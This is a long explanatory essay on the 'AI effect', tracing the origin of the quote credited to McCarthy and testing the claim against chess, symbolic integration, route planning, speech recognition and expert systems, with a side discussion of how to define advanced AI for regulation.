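# The AI effect: why achievements of artificial intelligence are discounted, and whether comparative definitions help

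## What the AI effect is and where the remark comes from

The AI effect is the tendency to discount an achievement of artificial intelligence (AI), or to stop calling it AI, once it works. The usual example is chess. Many people once regarded playing chess well as a mark of intelligence, but after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many said it had merely calculated. Writers usually describe the effect with a remark they credit to John McCarthy (1927–2011), the computer scientist who named the field in 1955: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

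People who repeat the remark tend to mean it as a complaint that critics of AI are bad losers who change the rules. That may be so, but the critics may instead have learned something, for instance that a machine can play superb chess without much of what they had meant by intelligence. The difference now matters to governments, which are writing rules for "advanced" AI and need a definition that will still pick out the right systems in a few years. One proposal is to define advanced AI by comparison with the best existing systems.

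### Did McCarthy say it?

The person credited with the remark probably said it, or something close to it, but the evidence is mostly one man's memory. Garson O'Toole (2024) described a search for its origin in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. O'Toole had seen the remark in three books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023). All three cite Moshe Vardi's 2012 editorial *Artificial Intelligence*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Vardi gives no source for the words.

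The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is only a few months older. It is in *John McCarthy*, an obituary that the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer wrote at the end of October 2011, within a week of McCarthy's death. Meyer calls the remark a phenomenon "that I heard John McCarthy himself describe". He could have heard it at Stanford, where he took McCarthy's course on the programming language Lisp and remembers standing in McCarthy's laboratory while a paper of June 1974 came off the printer. But he gives no date or occasion for the remark, and if he heard it in those years, he was writing it down more than three decades later.

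Retellings soon added to Meyer's account. A month later, Crick (2011), in *John McCarthy (1927–2011)*, presented the remark as McCarthy's response to the over-promises of AI in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Meyer had discussed over-promising just before the quotation, but he never said that McCarthy was responding to it. Both tributes use the same distinctive phrase about how close McCarthy came to denotational semantics, a mathematical way of giving meaning to programs. Crick therefore most likely took the remark from Meyer, so his version does not count as independent testimony. Vardi later used the verb "complained" to introduce the remark.

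A little evidence dates from McCarthy's lifetime. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, William Rapaport's compilation covering 1955 to 2019, reproduces an August 1992 exchange on the internet discussion group comp.ai. In it, Randy Crawford passed on a quip he had recently heard, "questioningly attributed to McCarthy", that AI is everything we can't do with today's computers. The wording is different and Crawford's informant was unsure of the author, but some people were connecting McCarthy with this sort of joke nineteen years before Meyer's obituary.

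### The older sayings

Whether or not McCarthy said it, he was not the first. O'Toole's search turned up a run of similar sayings, most of them from the first half of the 1980s:

| Date | Saying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | AI is a label for "problems which we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer" | Bertram Raphael, as reported by Donald Michie |
| 1979 | Each time a computer managed something, critics answered "but that's not thinking" | Pamela McCorduck |
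| 1979 | "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" | Larry Tesler, as reported by Douglas Hofstadter |
| May 1982 | "If it's useful, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
| September 1982 | "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
| May 1983 | If you find out what you are doing, "it isn't AI anymore" | Beau Sheil |
| 1984 | "If it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
| February 1984 | "Anything computers can't yet do is AI" | Anonymous |
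| 1985 | "If you understand how it works, it isn't AI" | Anonymous |
| April 1985 | An AI idea that people put to practical use in a sense "isn't AI anymore" | Roger Schank and Larry Hunter |

"If it works, it isn't AI" was in circulation by 1984, so Meyer's testimony can at most show that McCarthy said something many of his colleagues were saying. People also tend to credit a saying with no known author to the most famous person who might have said it. O'Toole found that the 1984 version was credited in 1988 to Edward Feigenbaum, another eminent AI researcher.

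The sayings make different points. For Raphael, a problem leaves AI when somebody solves it. In the joke of May 1982, work leaves AI when it becomes useful, while for Sheil and in the joke of September 1982, it leaves when it is understood. These conditions differ, since plenty of useful software is poorly understood. McCorduck's critics deny that what the program did was thinking, which is different from reclassifying the program.

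Tesler's case shows how easily one of these points turns into another. Tesler was a computer scientist best known for his work on user interfaces, and Hofstadter quoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the *CV* on his website, Tesler dated the saying to about 1970 and corrected it. By his account, he had said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they suppose to be unique to it, so they must regard whatever a machine or an animal turns out to do as something other than intelligence. In Hofstadter's version, this claim about human pride became a claim about which research is called "AI". Hofstadter knew Tesler personally. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. “Larry” Tesler* (2013), Tesler recalls that they met in their first week at university and had been friends ever since. Tesler's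 correction is itself a recollection, and the earliest printed use of his preferred wording in O'Toole's list is from 2017, in a quotation by Kasparov.

Nobody seems to know who coined the name "AI effect". Tesler wrote only that "others" had since given his theorem this name. None of the sayings that O'Toole collected from 1971 to 1988 contains it. It was in use by the mid-2010s, and José Hernández-Orallo (2016) treats it as an established term in *AI Evaluation*, a paper based on a 2014 lecture.

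### Four claims that share the name

The term "AI effect" now covers at least four different claims about how people respond to machines. These claims need different evidence, so a case that supports one may not support the others.

**Relabelling** happens when people stop calling a working technique "AI" and call it ordinary software or give it another field's name. Meyer's example is automatic garbage collection, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. It was once advanced AI and is now an algorithm that stops a phone from freezing. O'Toole's example is symbolic mathematics, meaning programs that factorise polynomials or integrate functions, which moved from AI to the study of algorithms as it succeeded. According to a 1994 message in Rapaport's compilation, even windows and menus once passed for an AI technique, on the theory that a menu lists the words a computer can understand.

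Showing that a technique was relabelled requires documents from two dates that call it by different names. It also requires some idea of why the name changed, because success is not the only possible reason. Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that during "AI winters", when funders lost faith in the field, research on its practical problems often continued without the label. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, neural networks, when they revived, were until recently more likely to be branded "machine learning" than "AI". Researchers who drop a name because of its bad reputation are protecting their grants, which has little to do with whether the technique works. Neural networks have since regained the "AI" name, and O'Toole, writing in 2024, suspected that the whole attitude might be obsolete. Bender also argues that "AI" has never referred to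 a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, it is hard to see what mistake a person makes by moving a technique in or out of the category.

**Discounting** is the response of McCorduck's critics, who admit the achievement and say that it shows no real intelligence. When IBM's program Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle said, as Vardi reports, that IBM had made "an ingenious program, not a computer that can think". (McCarthy himself was rather dismissive of Deep Blue.)

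Searle's verdict is often offered as an example of the AI effect, but it is a poor one. He had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, so he would have said the same of Watson had it lost. Better evidence of bias would be people who named a task in advance as proof of intelligence, then stopped counting it as proof once a machine had done it, without a new reason. Stronger still would be an experiment in which judges rate the same work lower when they believe a machine produced it.

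Some people did name tasks in advance. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, quotes the journalist Kevin Kelly, who wrote in 2014 that we would once have thought only a superintelligent AI could drive a car or win at chess or *Jeopardy!*, and that each feat looked "obviously mechanical" once a machine had done it. Bailey then asks why anyone had believed this about chess. Hernández-Orallo's explanation of the effect suggests an answer. Engineers build a system for one function, and it often performs that function more predictably than a person would, without having intelligence in any fuller sense. People had assumed that the task required general intelligence because the humans who could do it had general intelligence. The machine showed that the task could be done without it. On this account, the people who discounted the achievement had learned something about the task, although they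 may have been slow to admit that their earlier view was wrong.

A **revised standard** is a new test of intelligence that people adopt after a machine has met the old one. The best-known old test is conversation. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed messages. As Bender says, it is easy to see why open-ended conversation would have looked like good evidence of thought at the time. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules, mostly to turn its users' statements back into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. ELIZA did not pass Turing's test in any strict sense, but it gave people a reason to trust conversation less as a sign of thought.

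ELIZA also gave its name to an error in the opposite direction. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a computer with understanding because it produces fluent language. A stricter test may be a sensible correction for this error, which complicates the claim that the AI effect is a bias. Timing can help distinguish a correction from an evasion. A new test is easier to defend if critics had identified the fault in the old one before a machine passed it, although a fault found afterwards may still be real.

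**Habituation** means getting used to change, so that each further step attracts less notice. Meyer describes it in the sentence after the one on garbage collection, saying that we have become used to computers beating chess champions, which critics of AI once thought unthinkable. A person can become habituated without changing their opinion, still believing that chess programs are intelligent but paying little attention when the next one wins. Evidence for habituation would come from comparing attention or surprise, measured by news coverage or volunteers' ratings, for steps of similar size at different times. It is hard to establish that the steps are similar in size, and if later ones are smaller, falling interest reflects good judgement instead of habituation.

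### Definitions with the effect built in

Sometimes the AI effect follows from the definition of AI alone, without any psychological cause. The clearest case is a 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich, which defined AI as research into getting computers to do "things at which, at the moment, people are better" (quoted in Wolfgang Ertel's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

Rich's definition limits AI to tasks at which people are better than computers "at the moment", so the tasks it covers change over time. When computers catch up with people at any task, research on that task stops being AI. Under this definition, AI can therefore have no finished successes, however well it does. Ertel himself applies this to chess without any sign of regret, writing that building chess computers has "lost relevance" for AI because they already play at or above the level of grandmasters.

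Rich's condition is slightly looser than the remark credited to McCarthy, because a program that works but does worse than a person stays in the field. Raphael's condition is stricter, since a problem leaves the field as soon as we know how to solve it properly, whether or not the resulting program outperforms people. Another definition in Rapaport's compilation, which Wm Leler posted to a discussion group in December 1985, falls somewhere between the two. It limits AI to problems that have no known efficient solution but must have one, because some intelligence already solves them. Leler's example was recognising animal faces, which infants can do. Once someone finds an efficient method, that problem also leaves the field.

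Rich's definition avoids a problem that Ertel finds in an encyclopedia definition from 1991, which describes AI as the ability of computers to solve problems that we associate with the higher intellectual powers of humans. Ertel objects that multiplying two 20-digit numbers is such a problem, so every computer would be an AI system. Rich's definition excludes calculators. Researchers can also use it to decide what to work on next, and Ertel expects it to be up to date even in 2050, which assumes that there will still be things at which people are better. However, a researcher who says "chess is no longer AI" is applying the definition correctly, and we can't infer from her remark that she thinks less of chess programs than she used to.

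Some definitions do not depend on what computers can currently do. William Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) sets out two early ones. McCarthy and his co-authors wrote in 1955 of getting a machine to do what "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1968 of making machines do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". Both compare the machine with a human being, so a chess program that qualified in 1968 still qualifies after it improves. Minsky's wording would exclude a task if we discovered that it never required intelligence, but someone would have to make that case, whereas Rich's definition can exclude a task without any argument.

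### Terms for the regulatory question

Rich compared computers with people, whereas a **comparative definition**, in the sense that matters for regulation, picks out AI systems by comparing them with the best AI systems of some date. That date may be the present (a *moving comparison*) or a stated year (a *dated comparison*). Like Rich's "at the moment", a moving comparison shifts with time, so a system can fall out of the class without changing, because others have overtaken it.

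The alternative is a **fixed threshold**, a number or named ability that stays the same as the best systems improve. The number is usually an amount of **training compute**, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses both a comparison with the most advanced models and a threshold of 10^25 operations.

**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that is as capable as people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed definition. A law that took effect when AGI arrived would invite every dispute described above, even though it would seem to have a fixed threshold. Anyone who disliked the law's consequences could discount the system in question or revise the standard for AGI.

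## Chess: from a test of thought to a matter of calculation

Chess is a useful case because, decades before anyone built a champion chess machine, people said in print what one would prove. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing one of the first chess programs, called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article of February 1996, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade.

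Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which he labelled a speculation: no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

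Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that building a chess machine would teach us how people think, while Hofstadter thought the machine itself would have to be generally intelligent. They all assumed there was no shortcut to playing chess at the highest level.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess program like Deep Blue chooses its moves by a procedure called minimax, which takes a lot of computation. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores each position it has reached. The scoring formula, called an evaluation function, adds up such things as the pieces each side has left and the safety of the kings. The program then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose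 one move can lead to scores of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another to 0 or +1. The program picks the second because its worst outcome is better.

The difficulty is the number of positions. If each position has about 40 legal moves, three moves by each side produce 40^6 sequences, or roughly 4.1 billion. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997, so it could have worked through these in about 20 seconds. Searching one further move by each side would have taken about nine hours. Programs therefore skip whatever they can prove irrelevant. If a program already has a move that leaves it level at worst, and finds that another move loses the queen to one reply, it can drop the losing move without looking at the other replies.

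IBM's engineers added a good deal to this scheme. Hoane and Hsu (2001), writing with their colleague Murray Campbell, credit the machine's success to a purpose-built chess chip, many processors searching in parallel, deeper search along selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmasters' games. The result could do nothing except play chess. (The European Commission has since used a minimax chess program as an example of software outside the EU's AI Act.)

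In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov but lost the match, 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch, 3.5–2.5. According to the Computer History Museum, this was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

### What Kasparov, Hofstadter and McCarthy made of it

Kasparov at first took Deep Blue's play as a sign of intelligence. In the first game of their 1996 match, the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate return, which he thought a computer would never do. In TIME's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He was "reassured" when he later learned that Deep Blue had calculated all the way to winning the pawn back six moves on, so the move was not a real sacrifice. He still wondered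 whether a move is intelligent if the computer makes it for completely different reasons from his, but said he had no time to answer.

In 2010, Kasparov wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. Resentment at losing does not explain this reassurance, because he had already offered it in 1996, when he had just beaten Deep Blue.

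Hofstadter changed his mind at about the same time, a year before the machine beat Kasparov in a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times in February 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he had learned that a chess player could bypass deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. His new standard was music and literature, which he thought had an emotional depth that chess lacked. If a computer created either at an artistic level, he would feel that it was "a terrible thing".

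Hofstadter had another objection, which was more about science than intelligence. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in a 2013 profile excerpted by Longreads, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. In his view, the machine's play told us nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a board. If he was right, the hope of Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed as well.

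John McCarthy, the supposed source of the remark that things are no longer called AI once they work, criticized computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997), his review of a history of the field, published in *Science* a month after the rematch. He called the victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had described chess as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly used in early genetics experiments. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have taught them something but mainly produced very fast flies.

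He had a specific loss in mind. Human players consider only a few promising moves. Early programs tried to do the same, but they sometimes threw out good moves, and from about 1969 programmers let the machine examine everything instead. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position, and programmers gave that up too. McCarthy described this as substituting computer power for thought. (He added in a footnote that, he had been told, Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.)

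McCarthy (1989) had already made this complaint eight years before the rematch, in a talk called *The Fruitfly on the Fly*. He said that the computer chess community consisted of "sportsmen and businessmen", neither of whom had much reason to publish how their programs worked. Yet in the same talk he told philosophers who thought machine intelligence impossible to consider how fast chess programs were improving. So although he thought computer chess was badly run as science, he was still willing to count it as progress towards machine intelligence, which is quite different from saying that it was no longer AI.

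### Pride or learning

Some observers at the time suspected hurt pride. Science Musings (1996) reported that most commentators were relieved when Kasparov won the first match, and attributed their unease to a fear that human minds resemble Deep Blue more than we would like. After the rematch, Johnson wrote in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer* that Kasparov's loss was eerie on reflection, though easy to explain away, since nobody would be surprised if he lost a race to a train. Commentators also quickly proposed new tests. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, Selmer Bringsjord, who studies AI and philosophy, argues that chess reduces in theory to mathematical operations and that the true test is the ability to create, such as by writing fiction. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo had asked in 1996 what the next "arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go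 or filling in a tax form without getting an audit.

These are impressions of a mood that nobody measured. Measuring it would not settle whether people were right to discount chess, because people who are relieved to find a reason may still have found a good one. TIME's *How Hard Is Chess* gives the reason most plainly. It argues that people have to think to add and multiply, but nobody credits a pocket calculator with a mind, so the calculator shows that sums don't require one.

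A little probability shows why this can be a sound inference. Take the odds that a machine is generally intelligent, meaning the probability that it is divided by the probability that it isn't. When the machine passes a test, those odds should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

probability of passing if generally intelligent ÷ probability of passing if not

Suppose, for illustration, that before Deep Blue a reasonable person put the first probability at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so someone who started at odds of 1 to 20 (about 5%) should move to 9 to 20 (about 31%). Now suppose this person learns that a narrow search program, given fast enough hardware, also passes with probability 0.9. The ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 20. The machine's play is the same in both calculations, but the person has learned something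 about the test. Because they learned it from the event that was supposed to be the proof, an honest correction can look like an evasion.

The same arithmetic limits what a critic can claim. A ratio of 1 means that the victory is not evidence for or against general intelligence. The ratio falls only if someone can point to a narrow method that works, so a critic who merely says there must be some trick cannot use the second calculation. Not everyone has to start from 9, either. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Davis recalled finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be deceiving him.

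Simon disagreed with Hofstadter and said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," though he admitted that he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. For him thinking meant recognising what matters and searching selectively, and Deep Blue discarded useless lines as it went. Both men knew roughly how the machine worked, so their disagreement was mostly about the word "thinking".

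An endgame position in Hans Berliner's 1974 dissertation had already provided a smaller case of the same kind. Berliner meant it to show that programs needed a global strategy. White's king has to walk around a chain of pawns, and a program looking five half-moves ahead would not find this plan. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the World Computer Chess Championship to try the position on their programs. Every program solved it in three to twenty seconds, by brute force helped by a table of positions it had already examined, so the position no longer tested strategy. McCarthy pointed out that a person would find the problem no harder if the king started further away, so that the winning march took 14 moves instead of 10. It may well be harder for a program that has to search through the extra moves. Varying a problem this way can reveal which method is being used, although McCarthy did not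 report trying this variation on the programs.

### Four questions for a revised standard

The calculation suggests what to ask when critics replace one test of intelligence with another:

1. Did anyone state the old standard beforehand? If not, nobody has moved it.
2. Would people pass the new one? If most people would fail, a machine's failure says little.
3. Does the critic say what would suffice? A critic who never does can go on raising the bar forever.
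4. Has anyone shown that the machine fails elsewhere? Such a failure is evidence that the pass came from a narrow method.

Hofstadter did state the old standard, in a book that won a Pulitzer Prize, and he openly admitted that he had been wrong about it. His new standard is less convincing than his reason for dropping the old one. Most people never create music or literature at an artistic level, and the phrase is vague enough that people could argue about whether a given computer has. The world chess title had the first defect too, since almost nobody could beat Kasparov, yet nobody inferred that the rest of humanity couldn't think. A test that most people fail can still be informative when a machine passes it, as long as we don't count failure against the machine.

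McCarthy made a much more definite proposal, that tournaments admit only programs running under severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a single design of machine. Human players would easily meet the spirit of this limit, since he estimated that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human to play at its level. He proposed the limit to improve the science, but did not promise to call the winner intelligent.

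His list of what the programs lacked also seems to have grown. One of his three criticisms in 1997 was that programs could not divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, as human players often do. He argued that on a board of 8 by 32 squares, people would play almost as well as usual while programs would flounder. But in the published version of his 1989 talk, he says that in human chess a position "is considered as a whole", and that division is vital only in Go. He may have thought harder about it by 1997, or the editors who wrote up the talk may have simplified what he said.

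John Searle's reaction does badly on these questions. He called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. He had never offered chess as a test, so he did not revise his standard. People would meet it, but he gave no way to tell whether a machine did.

The critics' best evidence concerns the last question. Davis noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever stand on a white one. Kasparov also found a weakness in its play. When he slightly changed the order of a familiar opening in 1996, the machine could not match the position to similar ones in its database, so it began calculating from scratch and failed to find a good plan. The methods also did badly at Go, the most obvious neighbouring game, which offers up to 361 moves in a position, far too many to examine them all. McCarthy estimated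 in 1989 that the best chess program was three levels behind Kasparov and the best Go program twenty levels behind the Go champion, though the journal's editors thought he had overrated the chess programs.

So the critics had good reasons to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, though pride may have made them quicker to notice them.

### Was it a first step?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that it is a fallacy to assume that a machine's impressive success in one area brings the field closer to general AI. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which someone had described as a step towards it. She takes the argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called this assumption the "first-step fallacy". He quoted his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to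 climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Dreyfus saw common sense as the obstacle to general AI, and a machine can keep improving at chess without acquiring any.

One could object that intelligence doesn't have to be general. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a workshop at which David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, defined intelligence as acquiring representations and rules that help to solve problems. He was more willing than the other speakers to call competence in a narrow domain intelligence. Daniel Dennett, at the same workshop, reserved the word for knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do", and François Chollet has likewise distinguished intelligence from skill at a task. But even if Deep Blue was intelligent in a narrow sense, it may not have led to further advances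 in AI, which is a separate question that Krakauer's definition doesn't address.

The better reply is that Mitchell's argument concerns tasks, but the method is what matters. Two machines can win at the same game, one with a technique that works only for that game and the other with a technique that works for many tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes both kinds of technique. It says that programs eventually mastered chess only with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. In the 2010s, however, it says neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another, and DeepMind went from Go to protein folding. This concession is more persuasive because the column is unenthusiastic about AI and goes on to call large language models "engines of bullshit".

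Chess itself supplies the cleanest comparison. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It then beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, while examining far fewer positions per second. In a 2018 editorial in *Science*, Kasparov dismissed the recipe behind the older programs as "prosaic" but credited AlphaZero with superior understanding, and suggested that its approach might carry over to any field where a machine can generate its own knowledge. If he had been protecting human pride, he should have been harder on the stronger machine. (He did admit to being pleased that it played in a style like his own.)

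Mitchell could answer that AlphaZero still needed a closed world with fixed rules, and that DeepMind's success elsewhere took much more work. She would be right that nobody could have predicted the later successes from a chess score. But her three examples, Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, had different outcomes. IBM shut down the Deep Blue project soon after the match, and lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson. GPT-3's successors are the general-purpose models that people now use for tasks as varied as legal questions and programming, so those who called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence in 2020 had a better case than Mitchell allowed.

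## Working software that stopped being called AI

Most of Deep Blue's critics accepted that it came out of AI research, even though they said it wasn't intelligent. Programs that do calculus, plan a drive or take dictation also come at least partly from work that somebody once called AI, but many people now treat them as ordinary software. The usual explanation is that they stopped being called AI because they worked. This is roughly right for calculus and route planning, though the timing doesn't fit well, and mostly wrong for dictation.

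### Calculus

Symbolic integration started as AI research. Slagle (1961), in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, presented SAINT, a program he wrote at MIT under Marvin Minsky. Differentiating a formula is a matter of following rules, but no equally simple recipe exists for going backwards, so students learn a stock of tricks and guess which one to try. SAINT did much the same. Its most successful trick, according to extracts from Slagle's work in HOPL, an online history of programming languages, was to look for a part of the formula whose derivative divides the whole. Take

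∫ x sin(x²) dx

The derivative of x² is 2x, which cancels the x at the front. Substituting u = x² therefore leaves ½ ∫ sin u du, and the answer is −½ cos(x²) plus a constant. When a guess led nowhere, SAINT went back and tried another. It did about as well as a good first-year student.

Later programs guessed less. Moses (1967) still called SIN a heuristic program in *Symbolic Integration*. It solved most of SAINT's problems in less than a second. According to MIT course slides, its first guess was almost always right because Moses had worked out what makes integrals solvable. Robert Risch then devised an algorithm that doesn't guess and always succeeds if the expression has an integral made of ordinary functions.

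Rodney Brooks, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers understand some piece of intelligence, people say it is just computation. With integration, that understanding also changed the program. SAINT searched as students do and Risch's algorithm does not, so someone who thought the search was the AI part would have a decent reason to call the later program mathematics.

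The dates don't quite fit, however, because researchers were setting up a separate speciality while the programs still relied on guesswork. Turkel and Watt (2025), in *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975*, record that the field held its own conference, SYMSAC '66, a year before Moses submitted his thesis. Jean Sammet, who chaired it, was also the founding chair of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) special interest group for the subject.

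Minsky's explanation fits this case better. He observed that successful ideas from AI tend to grow into disciplines of their own. The historian Pamela McCorduck called the result an "odd paradox", since other fields absorb AI's successes and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems. This need not involve prejudice. People who work on polynomials have more to discuss with each other than with people who build robots, and much of the later progress came from mathematics. Fateman, reviewing MIT's algebra system Macsyma, credits its success to the new algebraic algorithms of the late 1960s and 1970s and to cheaper, better computers. The MIT slides, however, still list Mathematica, a commercial descendant of these programs, under AI.

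### Driving directions

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses route finding as his example of the AI effect. Appleton, in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI*, paraphrases a conversation in which Russell said that a phone finds driving directions with a classical AI algorithm from the late 1960s and early 1970s, which no one thinks of as AI anymore. Russell found the old saying about the AI effect a little unfair but in some ways accurate.

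Russell didn't name the algorithm. The best-known one from those years is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot Shakey had to plan its own way between rooms. For each place n that the program has reached, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. The program always extends the route with the lowest total. Suppose one partial route has covered 30 km and ends 50 km from the destination in a straight line, while another has covered 20 km and ends 90 km away. Their totals are 80 and 110, so the program extends the first. If that route eventually arrives after 100 km, the program can discard the second without exploring it, because no road is shorter than a straight line and the second route must therefore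 come to at least 110 km.

Raphael is credited with saying that AI covers only problems we can't yet solve properly. By that definition, his own algorithm no longer counted as AI by 1971, because he and his colleagues had proved that it finds the shortest path.

But part of A* was never AI. If h(n) is zero everywhere, the method reduces to one that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959 as a solution to a graph problem. An engineer building a navigation system can use either method, and it would be odd to expect them to mention AI. It is also hard to say who stopped calling A* AI, or when. AI textbooks, including Russell's, still teach it, so his "no one" must mean the general public.

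### Speech and handwriting

The history of speech recognition is mainly one of a new method taking over an old task, though the technology is often cited as an example of AI that became ordinary. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, the US defence research agency ARPA classed its 1970s speech programme as AI. Many researchers then believed that a machine would need knowledge of the world to understand sentences. To parse "fruit flies like a banana", for instance, it would have to know that fruit flies exist.

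Fred Jelinek's group at IBM did without such knowledge. It trained a statistical model on a large amount of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to help guess what a speaker had said. If the sounds fit "there" and "their" equally well, the program favored whichever more often followed the previous word. The richest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system had a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could take dictation this way, and in 2011 Apple brought the approach to iPhones with Siri.

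IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, so the method that prevailed in speech recognition had no AI label to lose there when it succeeded. Its origins are somewhat mixed, since the makers of the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking came from Carnegie Mellon, one of ARPA's contractors, as well as from IBM. People who say that speech recognition "used to be AI" are right that the task was considered AI, but the technique that succeeded largely was not. IBM later changed its use of the term and presented Watson, its 2011 quiz program, as AI, although Watson worked by looking for phrases statistically similar to the question.

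Handwriting recognition, by contrast, lost the name "AI" before it worked. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early neural network with a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights that strengthened or weakened as it learned to recognise images. "Neuron nets" were on the agenda of the meeting that launched AI under that name. Then in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognise, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks. AI researchers themselves had excluded the technique from their field while it was doing badly.

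Engineers and psychologists kept working on neural networks, which were useful well before most people went back to calling them AI. Bell Labs researchers began training them on handwritten ZIP codes in the mid-1980s, and in 1996 NCR built the resulting technology into its commercial cheque readers.

### Dropping a bad name

Researchers and companies also dropped the label on purpose. In the 1980s, start-ups sold *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules to the facts of a case to reach a decision, such as whether to approve a credit card purchase. An AI winter set in at the end of the decade, and the label became a liability.

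*If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), Eve Phillips's master's thesis at MIT, draws on about twenty interviews and the business press. Phillips found that most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" firms in the early 1990s, and that companies using the technology spoke of "knowledge management" or named the customer's problem instead. The Artificial Intelligence Corporation, founded in 1975, became Trinzic in 1992, but the new name came with a merger, which is a common reason to choose one. According to Communications of the ACM, the basic idea of an expert system returned in the 1990s as "business logic".

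A founder who calls an expert system "business logic" knows what it is, so the new name is marketing. Phillips argues that the start-ups had talked far too much about their technology to customers who only wanted a problem solved, so a firm that stopped saying "AI" may have become better at selling rather than hiding anything.

Her title also suggests more success than her history contains. People in the industry did tell her that they would no longer call a successful program AI, and some programs were very successful. American Express, for example, earned a return of 45–67% on the productivity savings from its system for authorising purchases. But few of the expert systems built in the 1980s ever went into use. Forecasts made in 1986 put the AI market for 1990 at between $2 billion and $12 billion, but revenues came to around $400 million. These failures gave AI a bad name, which gave people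 with successful programs a reason to avoid the term.

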